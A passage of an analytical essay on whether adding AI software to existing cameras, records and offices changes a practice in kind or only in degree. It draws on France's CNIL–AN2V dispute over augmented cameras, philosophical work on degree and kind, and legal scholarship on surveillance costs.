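# When adding AI to existing infrastructure changes its character, not only its degree

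## The question, and the dispute over France's cameras

Governments and companies are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to cameras, records and offices that they already have. A town might buy software that picks out abandoned bags in its street camera footage, or a ministry might buy software that reads its files. Some people think the software only makes an accepted practice faster and cheaper, while others think it turns the practice into something different that nobody has yet accepted. The disagreement can matter because permission to run the old system usually came before the software, and may not cover a different practice.

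France debated this question in 2022. On 14 January the country's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), published for comment a draft position on "augmented" cameras, video cameras coupled to software that analyses the images automatically. The draft stated that such processing changes the nature and reach of video. On 10 March the video-surveillance trade association AN2V objected, under the heading "Un changement d'usage, pas de nature" (a change of use, not of nature). CNIL maintained its view in its final position of 19 July, writing that the devices were "in no way a simple technical 'extension' of existing cameras" and "modify their very nature" (English translation by ActuIA, a French news site on AI).

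### What each side argued

CNIL started from the fact that an ordinary camera only records, so someone has to look at the images to learn anything from them. With software that analyses the images, a camera network can extract information about everyone who passes, all day. According to the legal commentary *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, CNIL saw a danger that personal data, some of it sensitive, would be processed on a massive scale and that the public would slowly get used to it. CNIL also worried that the same equipment could be used for policing, advertising or traffic counts, depending on the software. ActuIA reports that it saw a threat to the freedoms people exercise in public places, including assembly, protest and worship. These concerns did not depend on facial recognition, which CNIL dealt with elsewhere and excluded from the position.

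AN2V is an interested party. It had 155 members at the end of 2021, most of them manufacturers and large integrators, and by its own account they included nearly every maker of image-analysis software. Some of its arguments are good all the same. Its first, in the *Projet de position relative aux conditions de déploiement des caméras dites « intelligentes »* (2022), is that the video stream shows the same scene, just as accurately, whether or not a program is analysing it. The association granted that the use changes, but thought the cameras' purpose hardly did. On this view, CNIL was writing about an "augmented" operator as much as an augmented camera.

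The second, practical reason is that nobody watches the footage from a great many cameras, live or afterwards, because paying people to do it costs too much. Where operators are on duty, one person may be responsible for 50 to 100 cameras. An operator who divided an hour evenly among 100 cameras would give each 36 seconds. AN2V complained that critics call video surveillance ineffective and then refuse the tools that would make it work. Its factual point is not seriously disputed. France's human rights commission (CNCDH), in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), put the number of public cameras at about 90,000 and judged that they produce far more footage than people can watch.

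AN2V's third reason is that a human still makes the decision. CNIL's draft had described software that "presumes" an offence. AN2V replied that the software only brings a scene to the operator's screen, and the operator interprets it and decides whether to act. AN2V also argued that this intrudes less than the old arrangement. In its view, an operator who scans screens at random may follow someone out of curiosity or prejudice, or keep an eye on a neighbour, and has less opportunity to do so when the screen fills with relevant alerts.

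This last argument is probably AN2V's best, since it identifies a real abuse of the old system that the new one might reduce. The point about unwatched footage can also be used against AN2V, which presented the shortage of people to watch it as a defect that software could repair. If most footage goes unwatched, then no one examines most of the people who walk past a camera today, and analysis software would examine them for the first time. The dispute is over whether that is a repair or a new practice. The assurance that a person checks every alert also covers only part of the process, because the person judges the scenes that the software selects, while the software has already gone through all the others.

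The two sides were closer on versatility than they seemed to notice. AN2V answered that a program for counting people cannot estimate their ages unless somebody deliberately gives it that ability. This is true, but that person need not be the camera's owner. CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) reports on inspections at the interior ministry, where some investigators had used video-analysis software since 2015. BriefCam, one of the suppliers, had included facial recognition in an update. This made the function available to some of the ministry's services without any change to the cameras, although its use was illegal. CNIL learned of one case in which investigators used it.

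### What followed in law

The word "nature" mattered because French towns already had permission to film their streets. They do so under the Internal Security Code, and a prefect, the state's local representative, authorises the cameras. If analysis software merely extended a camera, that authorisation might also cover the software. *Caméras intelligentes* (2022), the think tank Renaissance Numérique's contribution to the same consultation, pointed out that this reasoning is weak because the prefect approves the installation of a camera, and knowing where it stands and what it is for does not settle whether a later use of its images is proportionate.

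CNIL concluded that the existing permission did not cover augmented cameras. Public authorities could not use them to detect or prosecute offences, even by adding software to cameras they already ran, unless parliament passed a specific law. (It has since passed one, for a temporary trial around the 2024 Paris Olympics.) Most other uses also needed a legal text, because European data protection law gives people a right to object to the processing of their data, and a passer-by has no workable way to object to a camera that analyses everybody in view. Anonymous statistics were the main exception. Under CNIL's guidance, *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique*, a transport operator may, for example, count passengers to show travellers which metro trains are emptiest, but a town may not run software on its existing street cameras to catch people dumping rubbish. Recorded footage falls under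 other rules, and police may search it with such software in a judicial investigation.

The industry partly agreed about the law. A second trade body, the Alliance pour la Confiance Numérique, gave the same reply as AN2V about use and nature. But ACN (2022) also described the software as a layer on top of the camera and accepted that this layer is legally a new processing operation. Both associations asked for changes to the Internal Security Code to allow for image analysis, which would seem unnecessary if only efficiency had changed. They could fairly answer that they wanted certainty because customers were refusing to buy for fear of penalties.

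France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, took up the legal point four years later. The city of Nice wanted software on its street cameras to spot vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and alert the municipal police. AN2V, which had sorted video software into five classes by how much it discerns about people, had argued in 2022 that traffic uses of this sort were no different from the automated road checks France already had. Although the proposed use was mild, the court ruled against the city. It held in *Municipality of Nice* (2026) that a law permitting cameras on public roads does not authorise systematic and automated analysis of their images without an express provision. The judges did not say that the software changes the nature of a camera, and they did not need to, because the law contained no such provision. The ruling therefore supports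 CNIL's legal conclusion, but CNIL's claim that the software changes a camera's nature still has to be argued for.

### What an AI layer adds

The French sources repeatedly describe the AI as a layer, a description that is useful well beyond video. Renaissance Numérique (2023) quotes a description of the change as the addition of a layer of algorithm to "classic" cameras, to automate the analysis that human operators had done until then. An AI layer is software that interprets, searches, joins or decides, added to existing infrastructure without new sensors or new files. Existing infrastructure here means cameras, records or offices that were built and authorised before the AI was added. The layer can be a separate product from another company, and its owner can replace or update it without changing the infrastructure underneath.

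On cameras, the AI layer mainly detects and matches. To detect, the software compares the patterns in each image with patterns it has learned from many examples, and attaches a label such as "person", "car" or "bag". It can then follow the labelled object from one image to the next and raise an alert under set conditions, such as when a bag stays put and its owner walks away. CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* lists eight events that French authorities may look for in this way at large gatherings, including a person on the ground, a fire and a crowd that has become too dense. In matching, which is called facial recognition when applied to faces, the software reduces the appearance of a person or vehicle to a set of numbers and looks for similar sets in other images. An investigator can use this to find where else a certain red van appears.

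Records need a different kind of work, which involves joining and reading them. A government may hold a tax roll, a vehicle register, court files and benefit claims in separate systems, with the same person's name spelled differently in each. Joining them means working out which entries belong to the same person by comparing names, birth dates and addresses and estimating how likely a match is. Clerks and ordinary databases did this long before AI when the entries were tidy enough. Reading is the newer ability. Much of an office's information is in letters, scanned forms and caseworkers' notes, which a conventional database can store but not interpret well. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can extract facts from these papers and put them in a table. Without collecting anything new, the office can then answer questions that previously required somebody to read the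 files.

Offices are the least obvious of the three because an office is a group of people, not a machine. These people have authority to do certain things, such as grant a visa, stop a benefit, or select a taxpayer for audit. Here the layer makes all or part of the decision. A program may sort applications by urgency, give each a risk score, recommend an outcome for an official to approve, or issue the outcome itself. These arrangements leave very different amounts of work to the official, and one can turn into another without any formal change, as when an official who is supposed to review recommendations has two hundred to get through by the end of the day.

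### Precedent and the Fourth Amendment

AN2V argues that society already accepts cameras, that cameras with software are still cameras, and that society should therefore accept them on much the same terms. This is reasoning from precedent. In the strict sense, a precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow when the facts are alike, and in countries such as the United States lower courts have to follow the rulings of the courts above them. In a looser sense, people treat any accepted practice as a precedent when they cite it in favour of the next one. No two cases are the same in everything, so anyone who relies on a precedent in either sense has to claim that the differences do not matter to the reason behind the earlier decision. Precedent saves people from arguing everything afresh, makes law predictable, and obliges officials to treat similar people similarly. It can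 also extend an approval to something that the people who gave it never considered.

In the United States, much of this argument concerns the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids the government to carry out unreasonable searches and seizures. The word "search" is narrower there than in ordinary speech. A police officer who looks over a crowd for a suspect is searching in the ordinary sense, but usually not in the constitutional sense. Broadly, the government conducts a Fourth Amendment search when it intrudes on someone's property to obtain information, or on privacy that the person can reasonably expect. A search must be reasonable, and the police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only on good grounds. If there is no search, the Amendment does not limit what the police have done. Courts have traditionally held that the police may observe what anybody could see from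 a public street, and a police department that adds software to its street cameras can say that it is still only observing.

French regulators arguing about authorisation and American judges arguing about searches face the same problem. Somebody approved a system for certain reasons and under certain conditions, and somebody else has now added AI to it. The system may only become faster and cheaper, with the reasons for accepting it intact, which is a change of degree. Or its character may change, because it can do something it never could before, loses a practical limit that protected people, no longer needs staff who could refuse, or stays in use after the reason for allowing it has gone. How can we tell which kind of change has happened, and how much should the old approval count until we know?

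## Difference of degree and difference of kind

AN2V's claim that software changes the use of a camera and not its nature relied on what philosophers usually call the distinction between degree and kind. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler developed this distinction in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about whether human beings differ from other animals in kind or only in degree. His definitions are more exact than any in the French dispute, and they help to show where the two sides were arguing about different things.

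### Adler's three differences

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler's example in *Intellect* (reprinted 2020), a later restatement, is two runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough for a difference in kind. Further ones make us surer of it, but on Adler's view they do not make the difference greater.

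Adler then divided differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, since we can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam. All three consist of the same molecules moving faster or slower, and the difference appears when their speed crosses a threshold. Adler called such a difference superficial because an underlying difference of degree explains it. A difference in kind is radical if no such threshold explains it. Adler believed that the human intellect set people radically apart from animals, but he hesitated to offer any other example from nature because he expected somebody to find an underlying difference of degree.

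If radical differences are that scarce, we should not expect to find one between a camera and a camera with software. AN2V's point that the video stream is the same either way is a good argument against a radical difference, but not against a superficial one, just as the chemistry of water doesn't help someone judge whether a frozen lake will bear their weight. The word "superficial" is misleading here because it describes where the difference comes from, not how much it matters.

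Soon after Adler's book came out, Judith Economos, then at the RAND Corporation, identified a weakness in its definitions in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968). By these definitions, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Unless we restrict the properties that count, every physical object differs radically in kind from every other, if only because no two occupy the same place at the same time. Economos also suspected that differences in kind depend on the model we are using. A gas has a temperature and a single molecule does not, but only because physicists define temperature for many molecules together. So we cannot use Adler's definitions to classify changes to cameras until we specify which properties matter and why.

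### How more can become different

The physicist Philip Anderson gave a reason to take thresholds seriously in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that new properties appear as collections of matter grow, and that knowing the laws is not enough to predict how large collections will behave.

One of the article's examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is shaped like a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and it inverts, or turns inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and physicists had not observed it inverting at any measurable rate, although in theory it must do so eventually. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect inversion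 at all. The same laws apply throughout the series, but someone who knew only ammonia would be badly wrong to expect sugar to behave the same way.

In very large collections of particles, the change can be abrupt, as when a liquid freezes. Anderson noted that such transitions are mathematically sharp only in an imagined collection of infinitely many particles. Real collections approach that limit, so even the change from water to ice is slightly gradual.

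Anderson also warned that there may be no useful parallel between these simple physical cases and complex cultural ones, so the article does not prove that a large camera network is a new kind of thing. It supports only the narrower point that two systems can have the same parts and follow the same rules but behave differently because one is larger. The article ends with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answers that they have more money. Anderson used the exchange to sum up his own view that having more of something is one way of being different, although Hemingway's answer sounds like a put-down.

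### Blurred boundaries

Someone who sees only a gradual change can still ask at which camera, or on which day, the system changed its character. This is a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle named after the word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap does not make it a heap. Applying the second premise 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap.

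Both premises look true and the conclusion is false, and philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Some think that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, which nobody can know. Others think that our language allows many places to draw the line, and that wherever we draw it a single grain makes the difference, so the second premise is false. A third group thinks that each step is very nearly true, and that the small shortfalls add up. Hardly any conclude that there are no heaps. Although we can't name the decisive grain, the cases well to either side of the boundary are still clear. Legislators regularly draw lines through gradual changes, as when they set the voting age at 18 without supposing that anybody matures overnight.

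Surveillance is harder to deal with than sand because expanding it may change what people object to, while adding grains to a pile does not change what people mean by a heap. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article about small intrusions, argues that people get used to each intrusion and then resign themselves to it. Because what legally counts as a violation depends on people's expectations, the threshold for objecting moves as well. If this is right, an official who compares each step with the previous one will find a small change every time, however much the system has changed overall. The better comparison is with the system as originally approved.

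### Four tests

To answer Economos, we have to choose which properties count. For an AI layer on existing infrastructure, the sensible choice is the properties that bear on why people allowed the infrastructure. Four working tests follow from this choice. If a system passes at least one, its character has changed, and otherwise the change is one of degree. The tests do not come from a court or a philosopher, and someone with other concerns, such as jobs or energy use, might want to add to them.

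A system has a new use if it does something the old one could not do on any realistic budget. Without the budget condition, almost nothing would count as new, because enough people with enough time could do by hand almost anything this software does. A town with 100 cameras and a few operators can find out what happened at one junction on Tuesday. It cannot keep a list of the junctions each resident crossed this month on any realistic budget, but with software it might. The distinction matters because the people who approved the cameras were not deciding about such a list, and because voters can hold officials to account only for powers they know the officials have.

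A lost limit is a practical obstacle that protected people and has now disappeared. If it takes a team of officers to follow one person for a week, the police have to choose whom to follow, and somebody will probably ask them to justify the expense. The expense partly restrains the police, as a rule would. Nobody wrote this restraint down, because nobody needed to, so its disappearance can easily go unnoticed. An obstacle that protected nobody, such as a shortage of typists that made an office take six weeks to answer letters, does not count as a lost limit when it disappears.

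A system passes the test of lost refusal when it no longer needs staff who could resist orders. A government that wants to read everyone's letters by hand needs thousands of clerks, some of whom may object, work slowly, make exceptions or talk to a journalist. Even if no clerk has ever refused an order, the possibility can affect which orders their superiors dare to give. Losing this check is not always bad, because a clerk who has the discretion to show mercy can also use it to persecute a neighbour. AN2V's best argument for its members' software was of this kind.

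Finally, the reason given for allowing the old system may not be true of the new one. Suppose a council assures residents that nobody will look at its recordings unless someone reports a crime, and later buys software that describes every passer-by as the images arrive. The cameras have not moved, but the assurance is now false, and residents who relied on it have not agreed to what the council is doing. This test is probably the most important of the four and the hardest to apply, because somebody has to establish what the reason was, and official records may give several reasons or none. A reason can also fail for causes unrelated to AI, such as the end of the emergency that justified a camera. The permission then needs another look, but the software did not cause the change.

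The tests overlap a good deal. When a limit is lost, the original reason for accepting a power often no longer holds, because people may have accepted it on the understanding that officials could not use it on everybody. A system that passes one or more tests may still be a good idea, but its supporters have to argue for it on its merits, since the old approval does not cover it.

### Two older yardsticks

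Sociologists had been trying to measure surveillance for decades before the French dispute. In *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973), James Rule compared the surveillance capacity of large record systems, including British driver licensing and American consumer credit. He looked at how much information each system held, how centralised its files were, how fast information moved through it, and how many points of contact it had with the people it covered.

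Each of these measures can rise or fall by degrees, so they are useful for comparing two systems, or the same system at two dates, but they would miss much of what an AI layer does. If no sensors or files are added, the points of contact stay the same and the stock of information grows only by what the software writes. Speed would increase, and centralisation might too. But a given increase in speed counts the same on Rule's scale whether or not it removes an obstacle that people were relying on. The measures also leave out whether staff might refuse and why a permission was given. Rule set out to measure what a system can do, not whether anyone had agreed to it.

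Gary Marx, another American sociologist, asked in 2002 what was new about the "new surveillance" and listed many ways it differed from the traditional kind. Restating the idea in *Surveillance and Society*, Marx (2005) wrote that traditional surveillance meant close observation, especially of a suspect, while the new kind uses technical means to extract or create data about people or places. Each piece of data costs little, and the surveillance can work continuously and from a distance. It is hard to notice, and it easily combines images with text and numbers. Organisations often apply it to everyone in a category, as when an employer tests all its staff for drugs. Automatic action may also follow very soon after a fact is discovered. Marx did not think that everything had moved in one direction, and in *Surveillance Studies* (2015) he found it harder to generalise about whether surveillance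 had become more deceptive or more difficult to defeat.

Some of these features correspond to the four tests. Falling cost can remove a limit, and a machine that acts on its own findings leaves nobody who could refuse. But Marx counted ordinary video cameras as new surveillance, so his list distinguishes a camera from a police officer on the corner better than it distinguishes a camera from the same camera with software, the change at issue in France. The list also covers only surveillance, which makes it less useful for assessing a program that decides visa applications.

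### Trying the tests

AN2V proposed five classes of video software because it found CNIL's term "augmented" cameras too broad. The last column of the table below adds the results of the four tests, which are not AN2V's.

| What the software discerns | AN2V's examples | What AN2V proposed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No people or vehicles | Smoke, river levels, loss of the picture | No prior authorisation, if the program keeps no images of passers-by | None |
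| 2. Moving things other than people | Stray animals, an emergency vehicle at a bollard | No specific rule | Usually none |
| 3. Road offences | Wrong-way driving, illegal parking, dumping rubble from a vehicle | The same notices and appeals as for automated road checks | Lost limit, and lost refusal if no officer reviews the case |
| 4. People, without personal data | Counting, falls into water, fast running, a weapon | Prior authorisation with reasons, under light rules | None for counting, lost limit for running |
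| 5. People, with personal data | Colour of clothes or skin, sex, age, gait, objects carried | The class that CNIL's position should have targeted | New use and lost limit, often failed reason |

The two methods give the same result in the clearest cases. Forest services have long paid lookouts to watch for smoke from towers, and nobody loses any protection if a program does it, so the difference is one of degree. A program that notes the age, clothes and gait of everyone in view makes a difference of kind, because it would let officials search a whole city's images by description.

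The cases in the middle are harder to classify. AN2V put weapon detection in class 4, although class 5 includes "objects carried", which surely covers guns. It also mentioned in class 4 that transport operators were asking for software to detect prams and mobility aids for disabled people. Detecting a wheelchair reveals something about the person using it. AN2V recognised the difficulty and asked for precise legal rules. The boundary between the two classes is blurred, but that does not make detecting smoke any more like recording skin colour.

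The classes also rank programs by the information they extract, which can be a poor guide to their effects. A program in class 5 might find a lost child by the colour of a coat, while a weapon alert in class 4 might send armed police after a teenager with a toy. AN2V answered the toy gun example by saying that the alert disappears without further consequence if the operator does not react. That answer is reasonable as long as operators are free to ignore alerts. If their employer disciplined them for ignoring alerts, the same program would at least partly meet the test of lost refusal.

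A speed camera is a new device, not a layer added to an old one, but it shows that a system can pass some of the tests and not others. An officer with a radar gun stops a few drivers and may let one off because there is a sick child in the car. A camera with automatic fines can catch every speeding driver who passes and makes no exceptions, so it passes the tests of lost limit and lost refusal. But the reason for checking speeds is that fast driving kills people, and that applies to the camera as much as to the officer. A country can reasonably decide to have speed cameras, and the signs and appeals that AN2V wanted to extend to its third class restore some of what the officer provided. Cameras that measure average speed along a stretch of road need more thought. They have to read the plate of every vehicle at both ends, including those within the limit, and an operator who keeps the readings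 has a record of journeys that no officer with a radar gun could have made.

A spelling checker in a benefits office passes none of the tests. It checks every letter the office sends, faster than any clerk could, but it gives the office no new power over claimants, and a clerk who disagrees with a decision can still say so. If the office then ran the same program on the letters it receives and treated a misspelt name as a sign of fraud, it would be screening every claimant for mistakes that clerks used to correct and forget. The program is the same in both uses, which is a reason to apply the tests to a system in use rather than to software by itself.

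### Unlimited constables

Police officers may stand in the street and notice who goes by. If a town of 100,000 people had an unlimited supply of invisible constables, they could follow every resident through every public place and write down where each one went, and each constable would be doing only what any constable may do. Following one person for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 constables working 40 hours each, so the town would need about 420,000 of them.

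Few people would call this an increase in police patrols. Yet the example contains no AI or any other machine, so whatever is wrong with it must come from the scale. The arrangement passes the test of lost limit, and it acquires a new use once somebody combines the notebooks. If residents tolerated patrols because an officer could watch only a few people at a time, it also passes the test of failed reason.

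Showing that each act of watching is permissible does not justify the whole arrangement, because whether one act is harmless may depend on how many others there are. Marx, in *Techno-Fallacies of the Information Age*, observed that one person skating on thin ice may often be relatively safe where 100 people would not be. This is true even if each of the 100 weighs no more than the first skater.

Unlike software, the constables do not pass the test of lost refusal. There are 420,000 of them, and many would be following friends or relatives. If the mayor asked them for the names of everybody who attended an opposition meeting, some would probably leave pages blank and some would warn the organisers, whereas a program would produce the list. Replacing the constables with software would therefore be a second change of character, even if the notes were identical.

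### Is "kind" only another word for "a lot"?

A sceptic might reply that these are all differences of degree. A "realistic budget" is an amount of money, obstacles usually wear away gradually, and an office with fifty clerks goes down to ten before it has none. On this view, calling the result a difference in kind only expresses alarm at a large change in quantity.

Much of this is right, and people on both sides do use the language of novelty when it suits them. Marx invented a surveillance enthusiast named Rocky Bottoms, who recommends the technology because it is revolutionary and then defends it by saying that every technique has an accepted traditional counterpart. The second claim is convenient because, if true, it would make new law unnecessary. The sociologist David Lyon thought that the very rapid growth of surveillance raised the question of a qualitative shift, and he saw evidence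 of one in how badly the older concepts and theories had worn. This is suggestive, though theories can wear out for other reasons. The law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron, in *The Right to Quantitative Privacy*, in effect accept the sceptic's description but draw the opposite conclusion. They distinguish quantitative privacy from the more familiar qualitative kind, and treat broad and indiscriminate surveillance as a threat to quantitative privacy. If they are right, a large enough quantity of surveillance is a proper subject for law whether or not anyone calls it a difference in kind.

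If every difference is a matter of degree, calling a change "only a matter of degree" does not defend it, because the difference between a warm bath and a scalding one is also a matter of degree. AN2V's claim that video keeps its nature would be true of every program in its five classes, including those it agreed CNIL should address, so the claim could not help anyone decide which programs to allow. The four tests would be less affected, because whether a council's assurance is still true, or whether a clerk can still stop a decision, does not depend on whether differences of kind exist.

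The sceptic is right that there need not be a particular moment when a system changes its character, and that not every borderline case has a right answer. A town that extends its software one camera at a time may never reach a point where it obviously has to ask for permission again. But it can choose one in advance, for instance by requiring a new vote before the software runs on more than ten cameras. That number would be arbitrary in the same way as a voting age of 18.

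## The argument that adding AI is only incremental

AN2V's defence of camera software is one version of an argument that people make about AI layers of every kind. At full strength it has five premises:

1. The organisation collects nothing new.
2. The software does only what an official was already free to do.
3. A person still decides.
4. Only cost and speed change.
5. A change in cost and speed does not change what a practice is.

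If all five premises are true, adding AI changes the system only in degree, and any approval of the old system also covers the new one. Each premise is true of many ordinary improvements, including the spelling checker in a benefits office, so the argument deserves a serious answer. The premise that a person still decides depends on what officials do with a program's recommendations, and the record of public offices is the best place to test it. The other four are partly about the facts and partly about how to describe them.

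### Old data and old permissions

The first two premises were central to a dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the department insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Running Claude on those records would not let an agency collect anything it couldn't collect before. The agency might also have good reasons to do it, since bought data can yield valuable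 intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, according to The Spokesman-Review.

Anthropic's supporters accepted much of this. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed a court brief supporting the company, among them Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, that the devices and data streams for monitoring a whole population already exist, including about 70 million surveillance cameras in the United States as of 2018. "The AI layer" that would join the streams does not yet exist, they wrote, and connecting them now takes a lot of human effort.

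The first premise is true by definition if "collects" refers only to sensors and files, because an AI layer adds neither. But AN2V itself told CNIL that cameras now produce data as well as images, and that it had received many questions about how long people may keep these data and what they may do with them. A town with such cameras gains a written description of its streets that it did not have before. A defender of the argument can reply that the description was already in the images, and that a detective does not collect anything by thinking hard about a file.

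That reply works well for one file about one suspect, but less well when software combines many records and infers something that none of them contains. It is also hard to reconcile with another of AN2V's suggestions, that details in an image which no program analyses might count as "dormant" and so fall outside data protection law. If unanalysed details are dormant, a program that analyses them makes them active, and the town gains information without installing anything on the street.

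A democratic argument supports the premise that officials were already free to do what the software does. Legislators decide what officials may not do, so a supplier that refuses to help with a lawful act puts its own unelected judgment in place of theirs. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions. But he thought that where AI-driven mass surveillance was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical. Officials were free to build such profiles but had no practical way to do it.

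A defender can answer that legislators can change a law, and that officials may rely on it until they do. That is a good reason not to punish the officials, but it is weak evidence that anybody has accepted the practice, because legislators rarely forbid a practice before it is possible.

### Is the rest only cost and speed?

Suppose that the data and the permission really are old. The next claim is that the software only saves money and time. AN2V gave a good example. Many camera systems have no round-the-clock operator, so after a crime the police may have to watch hours of unindexed footage. A program that searches by criteria such as coat colour saves them those hours, but they would have looked for the same person without it and found the same person.

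One objection is that software, unlike people, can watch video without getting bored. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, cited advice from US Justice Department experts that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching monitors. But a defender of the incremental view can treat this as a cost as well, since hiring three times as many operators would let each one rest for 40 minutes after 20 minutes at the screen. The same reply works for almost anything else that software does with video. For example, no officer can memorise 10,000 wanted faces, but 1,000 officers could memorise ten each and stand together beside the camera.

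The size of the savings weakens the argument that AI only makes existing practices cheaper. Someone who says that software is "only" cheaper than 1,000 officers beside every camera concedes that nobody was ever going to watch the street that way. The more of the difference we express in money, the harder it is to believe that the lower cost leaves the practice unchanged.

The claim that AI changes only cost and speed is often false in offices that employ many people, because clerks can refuse to do what they are asked, and replacing them with a program removes that possibility. For a police force that uses a small team to track cars or search footage, the claim is close enough to true to accept for the sake of argument. The remaining question is whether a change in cost can change a practice.

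### Costs that work like rights

There is a strong case that adding AI to existing infrastructure changes it only in degree. Police officers replaced horses with cars and card indexes with databases, and they were still policing. The US Supreme Court once declined to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. If making a practice cheaper were enough to change its character, a public body would need new permission for every improvement, and its methods would stay as they were when its rules were written.

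In the law essay *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) answered this using the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of a legal right, on which one person has a right when other people have a duty to refrain from doing something to that person. This defines the right by other people's behaviour, and a law is only one way to make them refrain, since a fence or the trouble and expense involved can also stop them. Surden called the last of these "latent structural constraints", meaning obstacles that nobody designed, which arise from the technology of the day and make some activity too difficult to carry out widely. Where society relies on such a constraint instead of a law, the people it protects have something that works like a right.

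Court files were one of the essay's examples. A single case can generate thousands of pages, some of them containing social security numbers or bank details. When the files were on paper, anyone who wanted these details had to go to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through them. The files were public, but searching them took so much work that hardly anybody did it to find a stranger's private information. Once courts put searchable documents on public websites, the people named in them lost that protection. Surden called such an event a rights-shift and compared it to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislator has to propose or vote for it.

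If Surden is right, the lack of a law against an activity is weak evidence that legislators chose to leave people unprotected from it, because they had little reason to think about the activity while it was too expensive to carry out. The essay also explains why structural barriers like expense tend to fail abruptly. Such a barrier usually prevents nearly all of an activity until it is removed, and then prevents none of it. A speed limit, by contrast, deters drivers by degrees, because fines can rise with speed and some people will break the limit anyway.

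This reasoning could easily justify too much. The difficulty of searching paper files protected fraudsters from journalists as well as divorced couples from their neighbours, and not all of that protection was worth keeping. Surden agreed that such barriers block harmless and useful activities along with unwanted ones, and left policymakers to decide which interests deserve protection. The essay's rule of thumb was "least constraint": forbid behaviour known to be undesirable and allow the rest. Its proposed test was to ask what difficulty a technology reduces, what unwanted behaviour that difficulty now prevents, and what else could prevent the behaviour without blocking other uses.

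The second question is close to the test of lost limit, and its answer varies by case. A change in cost leaves a practice as it was if the cost protected nobody, but may alter the practice if it protected someone. The fifth premise is therefore false as a general rule, although it is true in many particular cases. This does not settle how far a cost has to fall before anyone should worry.

### The price of following a car

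*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what it would cost to track a suspect's car for 28 days by different methods, based on a Supreme Court case in which police had done so.

"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" puts an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following a car secretly takes about five vehicles, one for each direction the suspect might take and one to move ahead if the suspect does something unexpected. With running costs, this comes to $275 an hour. A radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car reduces the team to two agents in one vehicle, but they have to stay within a few miles throughout. With a GPS device, nobody has to follow the car. Two agents spend an hour attaching the device and an hour removing it, and the service costs about $40 a month, so 28 days of tracking cost the same $240 as a single day. Phone companies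 charge for location data by the day or the month, and agents can get it without leaving the office.

| Method | Cost of 28 days | People covered by $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | 54 |
| One car and a beeper | $70,760 | 141 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $2,800 | 3,571 |
| GPS device | $240 | 41,666 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | 333,333 |

The costs come from Bankston and Soltani, with phone prices from 2009. The last column, which is not theirs, divides a $10 million budget by each cost.

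They proposed that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and so normally requires a warrant, if it costs the police at most a tenth as much as the old one. The GPS device meets this threshold, because the beeper costs nearly 300 times as much. The beeper itself is an ordinary improvement, since following a suspect with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much. A newer device can also fall short of the threshold. A "Stingray", which imitates a phone mast to locate nearby phones, still needs two agents in a car, and at $105 an hour it saves hardly anything compared with the beeper.

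Bankston and Soltani called the tenfold threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and did not want cost to be the only factor. They defended the threshold on the grounds that a court could apply it without guessing what the public knows about surveillance. In response to the complaint about efficiency, they said that they welcomed more efficient police but not radical increases in police power without new legal limits.

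They compare each technique with the generation just before it, which seems to me a bigger problem than the choice of ten as the threshold. If three generations in a row each cut the cost to a fifth, the last would cost 1/125 of what the first method did, but no single step would have reached the tenfold threshold. Comparing each new system with the one that people originally approved would avoid this. Outside surveillance, the rule would also flag far too many changes, because a tenfold saving is often simply a benefit. The rule works best as a reason to ask whom the old cost protected.

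The FBI's use of GPS trackers shows the scale of the change. The bureau had about 3,000 in use when the Supreme Court ruled. Following the same cars in person, with five agents to a target, would have required 15,000 agents on duty at every moment, but the bureau had only 13,785 agents. If each agent worked a 50-hour week, it would have needed 50,400, nearly four times as many as it had.

### When watching comes before suspicion

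The last column of the table applies a simple model: an agency with budget B can watch B/c people if watching one person costs c. In a city of 300,000, police with $10 million to spend every four weeks can follow 54 people using teams of cars, or about one resident in 5,600. At the lowest price for phone tracking, they can follow every resident and have money left over.

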